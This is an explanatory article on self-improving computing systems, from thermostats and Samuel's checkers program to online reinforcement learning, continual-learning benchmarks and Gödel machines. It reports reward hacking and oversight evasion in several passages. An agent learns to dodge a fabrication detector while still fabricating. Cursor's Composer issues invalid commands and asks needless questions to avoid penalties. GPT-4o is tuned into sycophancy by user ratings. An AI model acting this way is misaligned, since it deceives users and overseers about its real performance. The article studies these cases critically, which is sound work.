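# Self-improving computing systems: whether learning from data leads to recursive gains in capability

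## What does it mean for a computing system to improve itself?

A self-improving computing system is a program or machine whose own operation makes it better at its task. It may make small changes, as when a spam filter adjusts its scores for suspicious words after each message a user deletes, or it may change the code that makes those adjustments. Engineers have built systems of the first kind since the 1950s. The claim that a machine able to improve machines could set off a long chain of gains dates from the 1960s. By autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies were publicly warning about this possibility, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026).

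Both "self" and "improve" need careful definition, because people use "improve" for changes that don't make a system better, and "self" for things as different as a checkers program and a company full of engineers.

### Three cases

A thermostat has to warm a bedroom from 14 to 20 degrees by seven each morning. It stores one number, the rate at which the room warms, which the factory set at 2 degrees an hour. The room actually warms at 1.5. On the first morning the thermostat turns the heating on three hours ahead, but the room needs four, so it reaches 20 degrees an hour late. The thermostat then moves its stored number a fifth of the way towards the rate it measured, to 1.9. The next morning the delay is about fifty minutes, and after three weeks it is under a minute.

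Arthur Samuel's checkers program worked on the same principle with more numbers. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, first wrote a checkers player in 1952 and finished a version that learned in 1955, according to Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*. To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead and scored each position it reached. It calculated each score by measuring features of the board, such as how many squares a player could move to, multiplying each by a coefficient and adding up the results. Samuel supplied the list of features but let the program determine how much each should count and whether it should count for or against a player.

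The program found the coefficients by playing itself. One copy adjusted its coefficients after every move, while the other kept its own fixed during the game. If the adjusting copy won, the fixed copy took over its coefficients. If it lost, the program made a large change to the coefficients and tried again. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that the program learned to play better than the man who wrote it in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable".

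The third case, which is recent, is a language model that edits the software around it. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and since computer code is text, it can write code. Engineers surround the model with software that feeds it instructions, stores notes for it and lets it run commands. Suppose the model has permission to edit that software. It goes through a log of failed tasks, finds that many failures involve long files, writes a small search tool, runs a fresh batch of tasks and keeps the tool if more of them succeed. Such edits can have a large effect even though the model itself stays the same. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* describes an unnamed experiment in which changes outside the model raised its pass rate from 40 to 62 percent.

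### What counts as an improvement

An improvement is a lasting rise in a stated measure of performance, with equal resources, on cases not used for tuning. Without any one of these conditions, the definition would include changes that should not count as improvements.

A program counts as improved if it performs better with the same computing resources. On a computer twice as fast, Samuel's program would search further in the same number of minutes and probably win more games, but the program itself would be unchanged. Alpha-beta pruning is an improvement because it gets better play from the same machine in the same time, by letting a game program skip lines of play that one side would never allow. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel's follow-up paper, calculates that a program with ideal pruning could search ten moves deep, counting each side's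 moves separately, in about five minutes. Without pruning, the same search would take over 1,000 hours. Samuel added that real games fall short of the ideal, though the saving could still reach a factor of a thousand or more. Pruning is not *self*-improvement, however, because people worked it out. The jump from 40 to 62 percent may not be an improvement in this sense either, because Gradient Flow does not report whether the two set-ups used the same amount of computing per task.

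A program that stores the answers to a hundred problems will score perfectly on those hundred but may be no better on the next one, so its score does not show that it has improved. Stored results do count as improvement when they help with new problems. Samuel's program also had a procedure he called rote learning, which saved some 53,000 positions from its games together with the scores it had computed for them. When a later search ended at one of these positions, the program could use the stored score instead of searching further. This helped in games it had not yet played, chiefly in openings and endings.

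The word "lasting" is there to exclude luck. The best-known example is the game Samuel's program won in 1962 against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as one of the country's foremost players. The result became major news. Jonathan Schaeffer later checked the game with Chinook, a far stronger checkers program, and his account appears on the University of Alberta's page *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. The position was level until Nealey gave up his last guard on the back row at move 16. Nine moves later Samuel's program also blundered, but Nealey missed the draw. In a rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight. It had improved a great deal since 1955, but the win over Nealey was poor evidence of how much.

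The hardest part of defining self-improvement may be stating how to measure it. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, asked who decides what "better" means if each AI system builds a better one. He suggested that each system might refine the definition for the next, so that later generations could differ greatly from the first, and he took this as a sign of how hard such a chain would be to start. More ordinary measurement problems have already occurred. In one experiment that Gradient Flow describes, an agent's score rose because it had learned to avoid triggering a detector for made-up statements, though it made up as many as before. In another, systems rated themselves as improving, but many showed no improvement on independent tests.

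Samuel had a similar problem, though no agent was misbehaving. The rules of thumb in his program affected one another, so he could almost never change one while holding the rest constant. He varied many things at once, ran incomplete tests and had to ["somehow conclude"](Samuel) whether the changes were in the right direction.

### The learner and the improver

In each of the three cases, the system contains a learner and an improver. The learner is the part whose performance on a task is rising. The improver is the procedure that changes the learner, including the update rule, the choice of data, the tests and the code that runs them.

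| System | Learner | Improver | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | the stored warming rate | the rule that moves it a fifth of the way | minutes early or late |
| Samuel's program | the coefficients in the scoring sum | the adjustment rule and the games against a fixed copy | results against new opponents |
| Model that edits its surrounding software | that software, with the model inside it | the model, the log of failures, the tests and the rule for keeping a change | share of new tasks solved |

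Separating the learner from the improver gives three grades of self-improvement. At the lowest grade, the learner gets better but the improver stays as its makers built it. The thermostat is at this grade because it updates its stored rate every morning but always uses the same "a fifth of the way" rule.

At the next grade, the improver gets better too. Imagine a thermostat that tries out different fractions for adjusting its estimate and finds that moving halfway brings the delay under a minute in one week, while moving a fifth of the way took three weeks. (In a draughty house the larger fraction might do worse, since one open window would throw the estimate off.) The room ends up no warmer than before, but the thermostat learns more from each morning's data. An improver should therefore be scored by how much it improves a learner given the same data and computing.

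At the highest grade, better improvers keep producing better improvers. This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, and a single upgrade to the improver does not qualify. People also use the term more loosely. Gradient Flow applies it to any system that improves the process generating its improvements, which includes systems at the middle grade. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, complains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that people use it for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that bootstraps itself. Telling the grades apart in a working system requires tests over several rounds of change.

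Samuel's program stayed at the lowest grade. He reported in 1967 that the adjustment of coefficients made quick progress and then reached a plateau, because the program could only reweigh features that people had listed for it and had no effective way to invent new ones. He listed this inability first among the program's most glaring defects and reported no progress on it in the eight years since his first paper. In a footnote, he observed that the people working on the program were learning how to make it search better. He wrote that it would be nice to give that job to the computer, but "no practical way of doing this has yet been devised."

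Unlike a thermostat, a model that edits its own surroundings could use its changes to make further improvements, because its learner and its improver overlap. For example, a search tool that helps the model with a user's files may also help it search its own log of failures in the next round of improvement. Measurements are needed to determine whether this help is large enough to matter.

### Some machine-learning vocabulary

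Most of the systems in later debates are neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Together, the weights determine what the network does. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed in the early 1990s, took in 198 numbers describing the board, passed them through 40 intermediate units and estimated the chance of winning. It had about 8,000 weights, while language models have billions.

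Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights. Sutton and Barto describe how Tesauro started his backgammon program with small random weights, so its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won, almost by accident. After each move, from the first game to the last, the program used the same fixed rule to compare the network's estimate for the new position with its estimate for the previous one, and shifted the weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later. After some 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as the best earlier backgammon programs, which had relied on extensive expert knowledge.

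TD-Gammon is also an example of reinforcement learning, which means training from rewards rather than worked examples. Its reward was zero except when it won. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) explains a current form for language models, which uses questions whose answers a program can check. When the model answers correctly, training makes the kind of text that led to the answer more likely. The method suits mathematics and coding well.

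A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the software around a language model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Changing the scaffold does not change the model's weights, so the changes are easy to make and undo. The gains are limited, however, because a better scaffold can only help a model use the abilities it already has.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Salvaggio points out that a benchmark covers only the kinds of problem that fit on a test.

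### What is the "self"?

The self is easy to identify in Samuel's program, because the same program that played also changed its coefficients. With a language model there are at least two candidates, the weights alone or the weights together with the scaffold. If the self is only the weights, a model that rewrites its scaffold has not improved itself. A LessWrong essay, *recursive self improvement is three different things*, calls the scaffold case improvement "of systems, not of minds", and warns that it could still do serious harm.

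The system can also be defined more widely, as a whole laboratory in which people and models together build the next model. Much of the 2026 news about self-improvement concerns systems in this sense. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. It adds that no AI system can yet design and build its successor without significant human involvement. Besides coders, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists theorists, engineers who scale up small prototypes, people who hunt for new training data and safety teams who check the result. Some of this work may be hard to automate for a while, and the article gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

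Eryk Salvaggio, writing in *Tech Policy Press* in November 2026, asked what exactly the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He takes his argument from a survey by Chen and two co-authors (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgment. Salvaggio argues that something has to generate that signal, and something has to change it when it stops being useful. His argument can be extended into an objection to the word "self", because it credits the machine with the work of the people who wrote an automatic grader's questions and decided what counts as a right answer.

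*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, states in a footnote that it uses "self" in a "purely structural way". It means a process that feeds back into itself, in which AI helps with AI research, which yields better AI, which helps more. The report suggests that "recursive auto-improvement" would do equally well as a name. It counts weaker loops that include humans, such as automated tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design, as arguably already at work. Improvement need not be limited to code, since a system may also improve through the data it leaves for its successors or through division of labour among many copies.

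This answers the worry that the term implies a person, but it leaves the human work uncounted. It also means that almost any industry improves itself if the boundary is wide enough, since steel tools build better steelworks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, separates weak recursion from strong for roughly this reason. It describes the use of AI to improve AI as a long-standing practice, and expresses alarm only about AI that controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. A claim that some system "improves itself" therefore conveys little unless it specifies the system's boundary and what people still do inside it, including who chooses the problems, who writes the tests, and who can stop the process.

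### From checkers to "seed AI"

Samuel wanted a machine that would learn a game. In 1965, Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, imagined a machine that could design machines. His "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good's machine would direct its own improvement, which Samuel had been unable to make a machine do, but Good offered no method for achieving this. Ray Solomonoff, another mathematician, worked through the arithmetic of such a process in 1985 and, according to Genewein and colleagues, was the first to discuss growth whose rate keeps rising in connection with self-improving AI.

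Most people now know the idea in the form given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. His "seed AI" would start out far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. It would need to understand its own design only well enough to make a first improvement, and the improved version would make the next. It would learn new content, as Samuel's system did, and could also change its own architecture. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" may have first appeared in Yudkowsky's paper "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", from about 2002, though this claim rests only on a software consultant's blog post, Heusser's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

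Anthropic's more recent definition, as quoted by the Harvard Gazette, is an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Instead of rewriting itself like Yudkowsky's seed, this system builds another one with new weights and its own training run, which takes a laboratory's worth of computers.

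## How does a system learn from sensors and people while in use?

The simplest self-improving systems, whose improver never changes, learn in a cycle. The system predicts, observes what happens, measures the error and adjusts, then does the same with the next case. Engineers call this online learning, as opposed to training once on a finished collection of data. (The word has nothing to do with the internet.)

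### A thermostat, step by step

Take another thermostat, one that stores how many minutes its room needs to warm by one degree. The stored estimate starts at 10. One morning the room has to warm by 3 degrees, so the thermostat predicts 30 minutes. According to its temperature sensor, the warming takes 36. The error is 6 minutes, and the thermostat applies this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.05 × error × degrees

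The correction is 0.05 × 6 × 3 = 0.9, so the estimate rises to 10.9. The next morning, again with 3 degrees to make up, the thermostat predicts 32.7 minutes, which is 3.3 minutes too short. The estimate rises to 11.4, and on the third morning the error is 1.8 minutes.

Each error is 55 percent of the one before. The gains shrink partly because the rule is fixed, so each day it removes the same fraction of a smaller error. They also shrink because the only fact to learn about the room is that it needs 12 minutes per degree. After ten corrections the prediction is off by about a second, and more data could only remove that remaining error.

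The rule multiplies the error by the degrees because it follows the slope of a loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. If we define the loss as half the square of the error, its slope with respect to the estimate is minus the error times the degrees. The rule reduces the loss by moving the estimate a small step against the slope. This method is called gradient descent, and 0.05 is the step size. Language models are trained with more elaborate versions of it, which adjust billions of weights instead of one estimate.

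Someone has to choose the step size, and a value that works on mild mornings can fail on cold ones. If the same room has to warm by 7 degrees every day, the first prediction is 70 minutes and the true time is 84. The rule then raises the estimate from 10 minutes per degree to 14.9, when the correct value is 12. The next prediction is 20 minutes too long, and the errors keep growing. A smaller step would prevent this, but the system would learn more slowly.

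With a fixed step, the estimate also never quite settles in a real house, since one morning with a window open can move it by a minute or more. Shrinking the step as data accumulates lets the estimate settle, but after ten years the thermostat would barely adjust if the owner insulated the loft.

### Regret

In *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, Zinkevich (2003) studied the general version of this problem, in which someone must choose an action in every round before learning how good the result will be. One application is farming, where a farmer plants a crop before knowing what it will be worth.

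The usual score for such a method is its regret. This is the total cost it has run up, minus the total cost of the best single decision that someone with hindsight could have picked and kept throughout. Zinkevich's method, online gradient descent, takes a step downhill on each cost as it arrives. The steps shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the round number, and if a step leads outside the allowed range, the method moves back to the nearest allowed point. After $T$ rounds its regret satisfies

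$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t)\;-\;\min_{x}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x)\;\le\;\left(\frac{D^2}{2}+G^2\right)\sqrt{T}$$

where $x_t$ is the decision in round $t$, $f_t$ is that round's cost, $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed decisions and $G$ is the steepest slope of any cost. In words, total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round falls towards zero. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 cuts the limit on the average by a factor of ten.

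The guarantee holds however the data are generated, even if an opponent chooses the cost functions to do as much harm as possible. It requires the cost functions to be convex, or roughly bowl-shaped, so that moving downhill cannot end at a low point that is not the lowest. The thermostat's cost function has this shape, but a neural network's generally does not, so the guarantee does not generally apply to neural networks.

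A system can also have low regret and still make large errors, because regret only compares it with the best fixed estimate. In the steady house above, the best fixed estimate is 12 and makes no errors, so the thermostat's regret is the sum of its own errors, about 13 minutes however many winters it runs. Now suppose the tenants open the windows every other day, so that the room needs 12 minutes per degree one day and 20 the next. The best fixed estimate is then 16, which is wrong by 12 minutes every morning. A thermostat with no regret could stay that wrong forever. To do better, it would need an input that shows whether the windows are open, and the update rule cannot add one. Samuel's checkers program reached its plateau for much the same reason.

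### Readings, demonstrations, ratings and clicks

A sensor measures what happened, and a system can use that measurement to check any estimate, including ones it didn't make. Once the thermostat has measured a warming time of 36 minutes, it can calculate how wrong an estimate of 11 or 13 would have been. Sensors can also mislead. A thermostat mounted above the radiator will learn how quickly the air there warms, rather than how quickly the whole room does.

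People provide several kinds of data, and each is converted into a training signal differently. In a demonstration, a person does the task, and training makes the system more likely to take the same action in the same situation. With a rating, a person scores the system's answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Clicks take more interpretation because the user is just doing their own work, and engineers decide afterwards which actions count as approval. All three record what people did or liked, which may not be correct.

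Ratings and clicks also carry less information than a thermometer reading, because a user who rejects one suggestion reveals little about the others the system might have made. In *Online Convex Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005) analysed the case where the learner finds out only the loss from the decision it took. Their method tries slightly varied decisions to estimate which direction reduces the loss. Its expected regret over $T$ rounds grows at most as $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ when the learner sees the whole loss function. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 rounds. Other researchers have since tightened the bound, but learning from clicks still requires a large number of them.

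### A code editor that retrains during the day

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit after every keystroke. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept the prediction. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) is the company's own account of how it retrains this model on more than 400 million requests a day.

The hard part is knowing when to show nothing, since a wrong suggestion interrupts the programmer. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25 percent. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. Showing it is therefore better than showing nothing exactly when *p* is above 0.25.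 Cursor's actual formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

Training then raises the probability of suggestions that earned a positive reward and lowers the probability of those that earned a negative one. The mathematics is valid only for data that the current model produced, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new data before it can take another step. In September 2025 one round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

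Jain reports that the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both percentages describe the same traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The model had mostly learned to leave out suggestions that users would have rejected. This is an improvement for someone trying to concentrate, but Jain doesn't compare the model with one trained on the same data in the ordinary way.

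*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, extends this method to Composer, a Cursor model that edits code and runs commands. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has got noticeably worse. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a trial that gave different users different versions, 2.28 percent more of the model's edits stayed in the code, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies and the delay fell by 10.3 percent.

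Training also led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. At first Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so issuing one on a task it was likely to fail let the model avoid the penalty for failing. Training therefore made such commands more common. Later the model began asking users questions when it should have been editing, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. People at Cursor fixed both faults by changing the improver. They counted invalid commands as failures to fix the first and changed the reward formula to fix the second.

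Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch. In a simulated test, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but in real use, people with work to finish notice that something is wrong. The argument depends on the reward matching what users want and on users noticing the cheating.

### When users reward flattery

People may notice a fault too late if they enjoy it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model gave answers meant to please people, and these validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

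OpenAI trains such a model with several weighted reward signals, for qualities like correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believes this change and others, including changes to how it used memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company called this an early assessment, so it remains unclear how much the ratings contributed.

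Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one largely measured the same approval that training had just been raising. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

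In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer, long before finding out whether the advice was good.

OpenAI gathered ratings, trained GPT-4o on them in a batch, and had people review the result before releasing it as one of its occasional updates, so the model was not learning online in the strict sense. The testers who sensed a problem had time to use the model by hand, whereas a five-hour cycle leaves much less time for that.

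### When decisions choose the data

Ratings can distort what a system learns from the cases it receives. A separate problem arises when the system's own decisions determine which cases it receives.

Some police forces use software that predicts where crime will occur. They send officers there, record what the officers find and feed the records back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls. Each colour stands for one of two areas, and the mix represents the software's current estimate of crime in them. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the only officer goes. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that area's colour goes into the urn.

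When both areas have equal crime, the mix settles at a random value that depends on the balls the urn started with, so the software never learns that the areas are alike. When the rate is 10 percent in the first area and 11 percent in the second, the officer ends up going only to the second, with probability one. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit more likely. The first area therefore supplies fewer and fewer records that could correct the estimate.

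Ensign and colleagues then simulated two districts of Oakland, California, using past police records and estimates of drug use. Assigning officers in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 percent of them to the busier district, but by the end of the simulation 100 percent were sent there. Adding crimes that residents reported, with equal weight, reduced the error but did not remove it.

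The proposed remedy is to discard some of the data. If officers go to one area 90 percent of the time and to another 10 percent, the software should ignore 90 percent of the crimes they discover in the first area and 10 percent of those they discover in the second. If both areas have equal crime, officers make nine discoveries in the first for every one in the second. Keeping a tenth of the nine and nine tenths of the one leaves 0.9 for each area. With this filter, the simulated urn moved towards the true proportions. A simulation of PredPol, a commercial product, also came to fluctuate around those proportions, though it stayed noisy.

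These results are proofs and simulations, and they don't measure what happened in any city. They also assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues consider that assumption generous and warn that the remedy may fail without it.

The same gap could occur in a code editor. If training makes suggestions rare in some programming language, few users of that language will have anything to accept, and the data will contain little evidence that the model should make more suggestions. Adding some randomness to what the model shows helps to prevent this, though it also produces a few unwanted suggestions.

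### Forgetting old skills and losing the ability to learn new ones

A system that keeps learning can also forget what it learned earlier. The thermostat stores only one number for the whole year. If it learns 12 minutes per degree in winter and 8 in spring, it starts the next winter at 8 and has to learn 12 again. Neural networks have a similar problem on a larger scale, because different tasks share the same weights and training on one can overwrite what the network learned for another. Researchers described this problem, usually called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, according to the benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026).

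In 2016 and 2017, researchers developed several ways to keep a network from forgetting earlier tasks as it learns new ones. One method, replay, mixes old examples into the new training data. Another estimates which weights matter most for earlier tasks and makes them harder to change. A third trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs, and a fourth adds new units for new tasks. More recently, researchers have kept the main network fixed and trained a small set of extra weights for new material, much as the thermostat could keep one number for winter and another for spring. All of these methods help, but each requires more storage or computing, or limits what the network can learn.

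A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually became worse at learning each new task, until they did no better than a shallow network. The researchers could maintain plasticity by continually resetting a small share of little-used units to random values. In these experiments, more experience made ordinary training work less well, which counts against the idea that experience alone will make a system learn faster and faster.

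Another drawback of updating a large language model's weights is that learning new facts from a small, specialised set of documents after the main training is still "highly data-inefficient", according to *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis (Yang, 2026). A company that trains a model once on its staff handbook may find that the model learns little from it.

### What deployed models do in late 2026

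Many deployed systems avoid these problems by not changing the model's weights during use. Their scaffold writes notes, lessons and reusable procedures to files, then adds the relevant ones to the model's instructions next time. After a command fails, for example, the scaffold can save a corrected procedure for the next task. *Continual Learning Exam* reports that Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex have built-in routines for memory and skills of this kind. Gradient Flow points out that companies building on other firms' models own the scaffold but not the model. Notes cannot overwrite anything in the weights, but they help only if the scaffold finds the right one at the right time and the model can use it.

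Other companies do change weights in response to users, but in batches. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. It tests them on prepared cases, has its own engineers and Microsoft's use them in daily work, and tries the most promising on a small share of real requests. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a broadly similar way. In both products, the weights stay fixed until the next release.

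Cursor's two models are the clearest published cases of language models whose weights change several times a day in response to use. Cursor pools reactions from all its users, trains a new version and replaces the old one, so a given copy of the model does not change while someone is working with it. Jain calls this approach unusual and says most other providers train on fixed datasets or with paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. That description dates from September 2025, and companies do not always publish how often they retrain, so other products may now use a similar approach.

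### An exam for learning on the job

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests agents whose weights stay frozen and that store what they learn elsewhere. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks drawn from 89 jobs, with 23,981 files and 19 simulated applications such as email and shared drives. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next.

In one task, a company uses an old version of an open-source processor design. At the first level, the agent lists what has changed in the newest version and which bug fixes affect the company's chip. At the second level, it uses that list to check whether one of the chip's counters can be trusted. It then has to adapt the fixes to the old design, prepare evidence for a security review and write a notice to customers, using its earlier results each time.

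Every agent went through all 120 tasks in the same order and kept its notes from one task to the next. In the first trial, it could submit its work once per level. In the second, a failed submission returned the general category of the mistake, and the agent could try once more. The researchers tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold, seven of which appear here.

| Scaffold | Model | Levels passed, one try (%) | Levels passed, feedback and second try (%) | Tasks completed, second trial (%) |
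|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| Hermes-Agent | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7 | 24.0 | 5.8 |
| Hermes-Agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Across all 17, the second trial raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Second attempts used more computing, so this is not an improvement in the strict sense, which requires equal resources. Claude Sonnet 5 gained the most, 13.2 points, but used more than twice as many tokens. The scaffold made a large difference even with the same weights. On the six models that ran in both, Hermes-Agent averaged 28.2 percent in the second trial and OpenClaw 16.8 percent.

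In the second trial, the median combination passed the first level in 62.5 percent of tasks and completed all five levels in 8.3 percent. This drop is not evidence of forgetting, because an agent that fails one level automatically fails the rest, and later levels have longer checklists. In the first trial, Claude Opus 5 passed the last level in 80 percent of the tasks where it reached that level, a higher rate than at any earlier level. The higher rate doesn't show that it learned, since it had already failed the tasks it found hardest.

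The marking is also strict, because a submission must satisfy every item on a level's checklist, and a level has 27 items on average. An AI grader agreed with human markers on 96.9 percent of items. If its disagreements were independent and just as common on correct work, it would pass a perfect 27-item submission only about 42 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 passed the first level in 79 percent of tasks, so the grader's errors can't be spread that evenly, but some of the failures may still be grading errors.

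The bigger gap is that no agent took the exam with its notes wiped before each task, so there is no control to show how much the memory helped. An agent that learned nothing from one task to the next could still score well if its model was good enough at the start. *Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges this and describes the missing run, which would use the same model, tasks, feedback and budgets but reset the stored knowledge each time.

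## How does a system deliberately rewrite itself?

A self-modifying system alters its own code, scaffold, weights or learning procedure. It repeatedly proposes a change, runs the changed version, tests it, and keeps or discards the change. It takes over some of the work that people did at Cursor, where the model changed every few hours but staff still maintained the training process. When the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands, they traced the fault to the reward and fixed it.

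The thermostat that corrects its estimate each morning by 0.05 × error × degrees could rewrite itself if it were also able to change the 0.05. Suppose it tries 0.1 for a week in which the room has to warm by 3 degrees every morning. Each error is now 10 percent of the one before, instead of 55 percent, so the thermostat keeps the change. Then the weather turns colder and the room has to warm by 5 degrees. The old rule would have cut each error to a quarter of the one before, but the new rule overshoots so far that each error is one and a half times the one before.

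The proposal was reasonable, but the test covered only one kind of week. Self-modifying systems differ most in what they accept as grounds for keeping a change.

### EURISKO and its user

Programs have revised their own methods for more than forty years. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. His Automated Mathematician used rules of thumb to propose mathematical concepts, extend them and judge their promise. Its successor, EURISKO, stored its rules of thumb as objects it could edit, so it could write a new rule, try it out and alter it.

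EURISKO stalled at the last step of the loop because it could not reliably identify which of its rules had led to a good result. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune by hand any rules that drifted in useless directions. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-wrote the survey, had already made this criticism in 1987.

Improvement through feedback is decades old. Samuel's checkers program used it in the 1950s, and by the mid-1990s Schmidhuber and others had a method that undid a program's changes to itself if they failed to speed up its rewards. Recent systems differ mostly in where the proposed changes come from. As Ren and colleagues point out, older systems had to search through a vast space of low-level code or raw weights, where few changes are useful. A language model can read a log of failures and suggest a sensible edit in an ordinary programming language. Good proposals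 are now much easier to produce, but a person or program still has to judge them.

### Rewriting by proof

The strictest test of a proposed rewrite is a mathematical proof that it is worthwhile. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a machine that may rewrite any part of its own software as soon as it finds such a proof. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

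The machine's initial program, $p$, has two parts. One deals with the outside world and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a piece of code that would rewrite $p$, together with a proof that running this code now would raise the machine's utility. Utility usually means the reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

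Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$ and $T$ the end of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ denotes the average over the ways the environment might respond. To prove anything about this quantity, the machine needs axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe how the hardware works step by step, the initial program, the rewards, the resources each computation uses and whatever the machine's makers know about the environment.

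The proof has to establish that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave } p \text{ as it is})$$

If the machine leaves $p$ unchanged, it keeps searching and might find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side includes the value of waiting. This stops the machine from accepting a small gain that would block a larger one. A rewrite may replace the proof searcher or even the utility function, but a new utility function must be provably better by the standard of the old one. Each proof also accounts for everything the rewritten machine will do, including its later changes to itself.

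Gödel's theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass over some good rewrites even with unlimited computing. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) give a related proof in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. Schmidhuber argued that limits of this type concern infinite classes of cases, while a real machine encounters a limited number of events in its lifetime and may well be able to prove things about those. In his example, the machine can prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth a moment's work without calculating the exact utility of the change.

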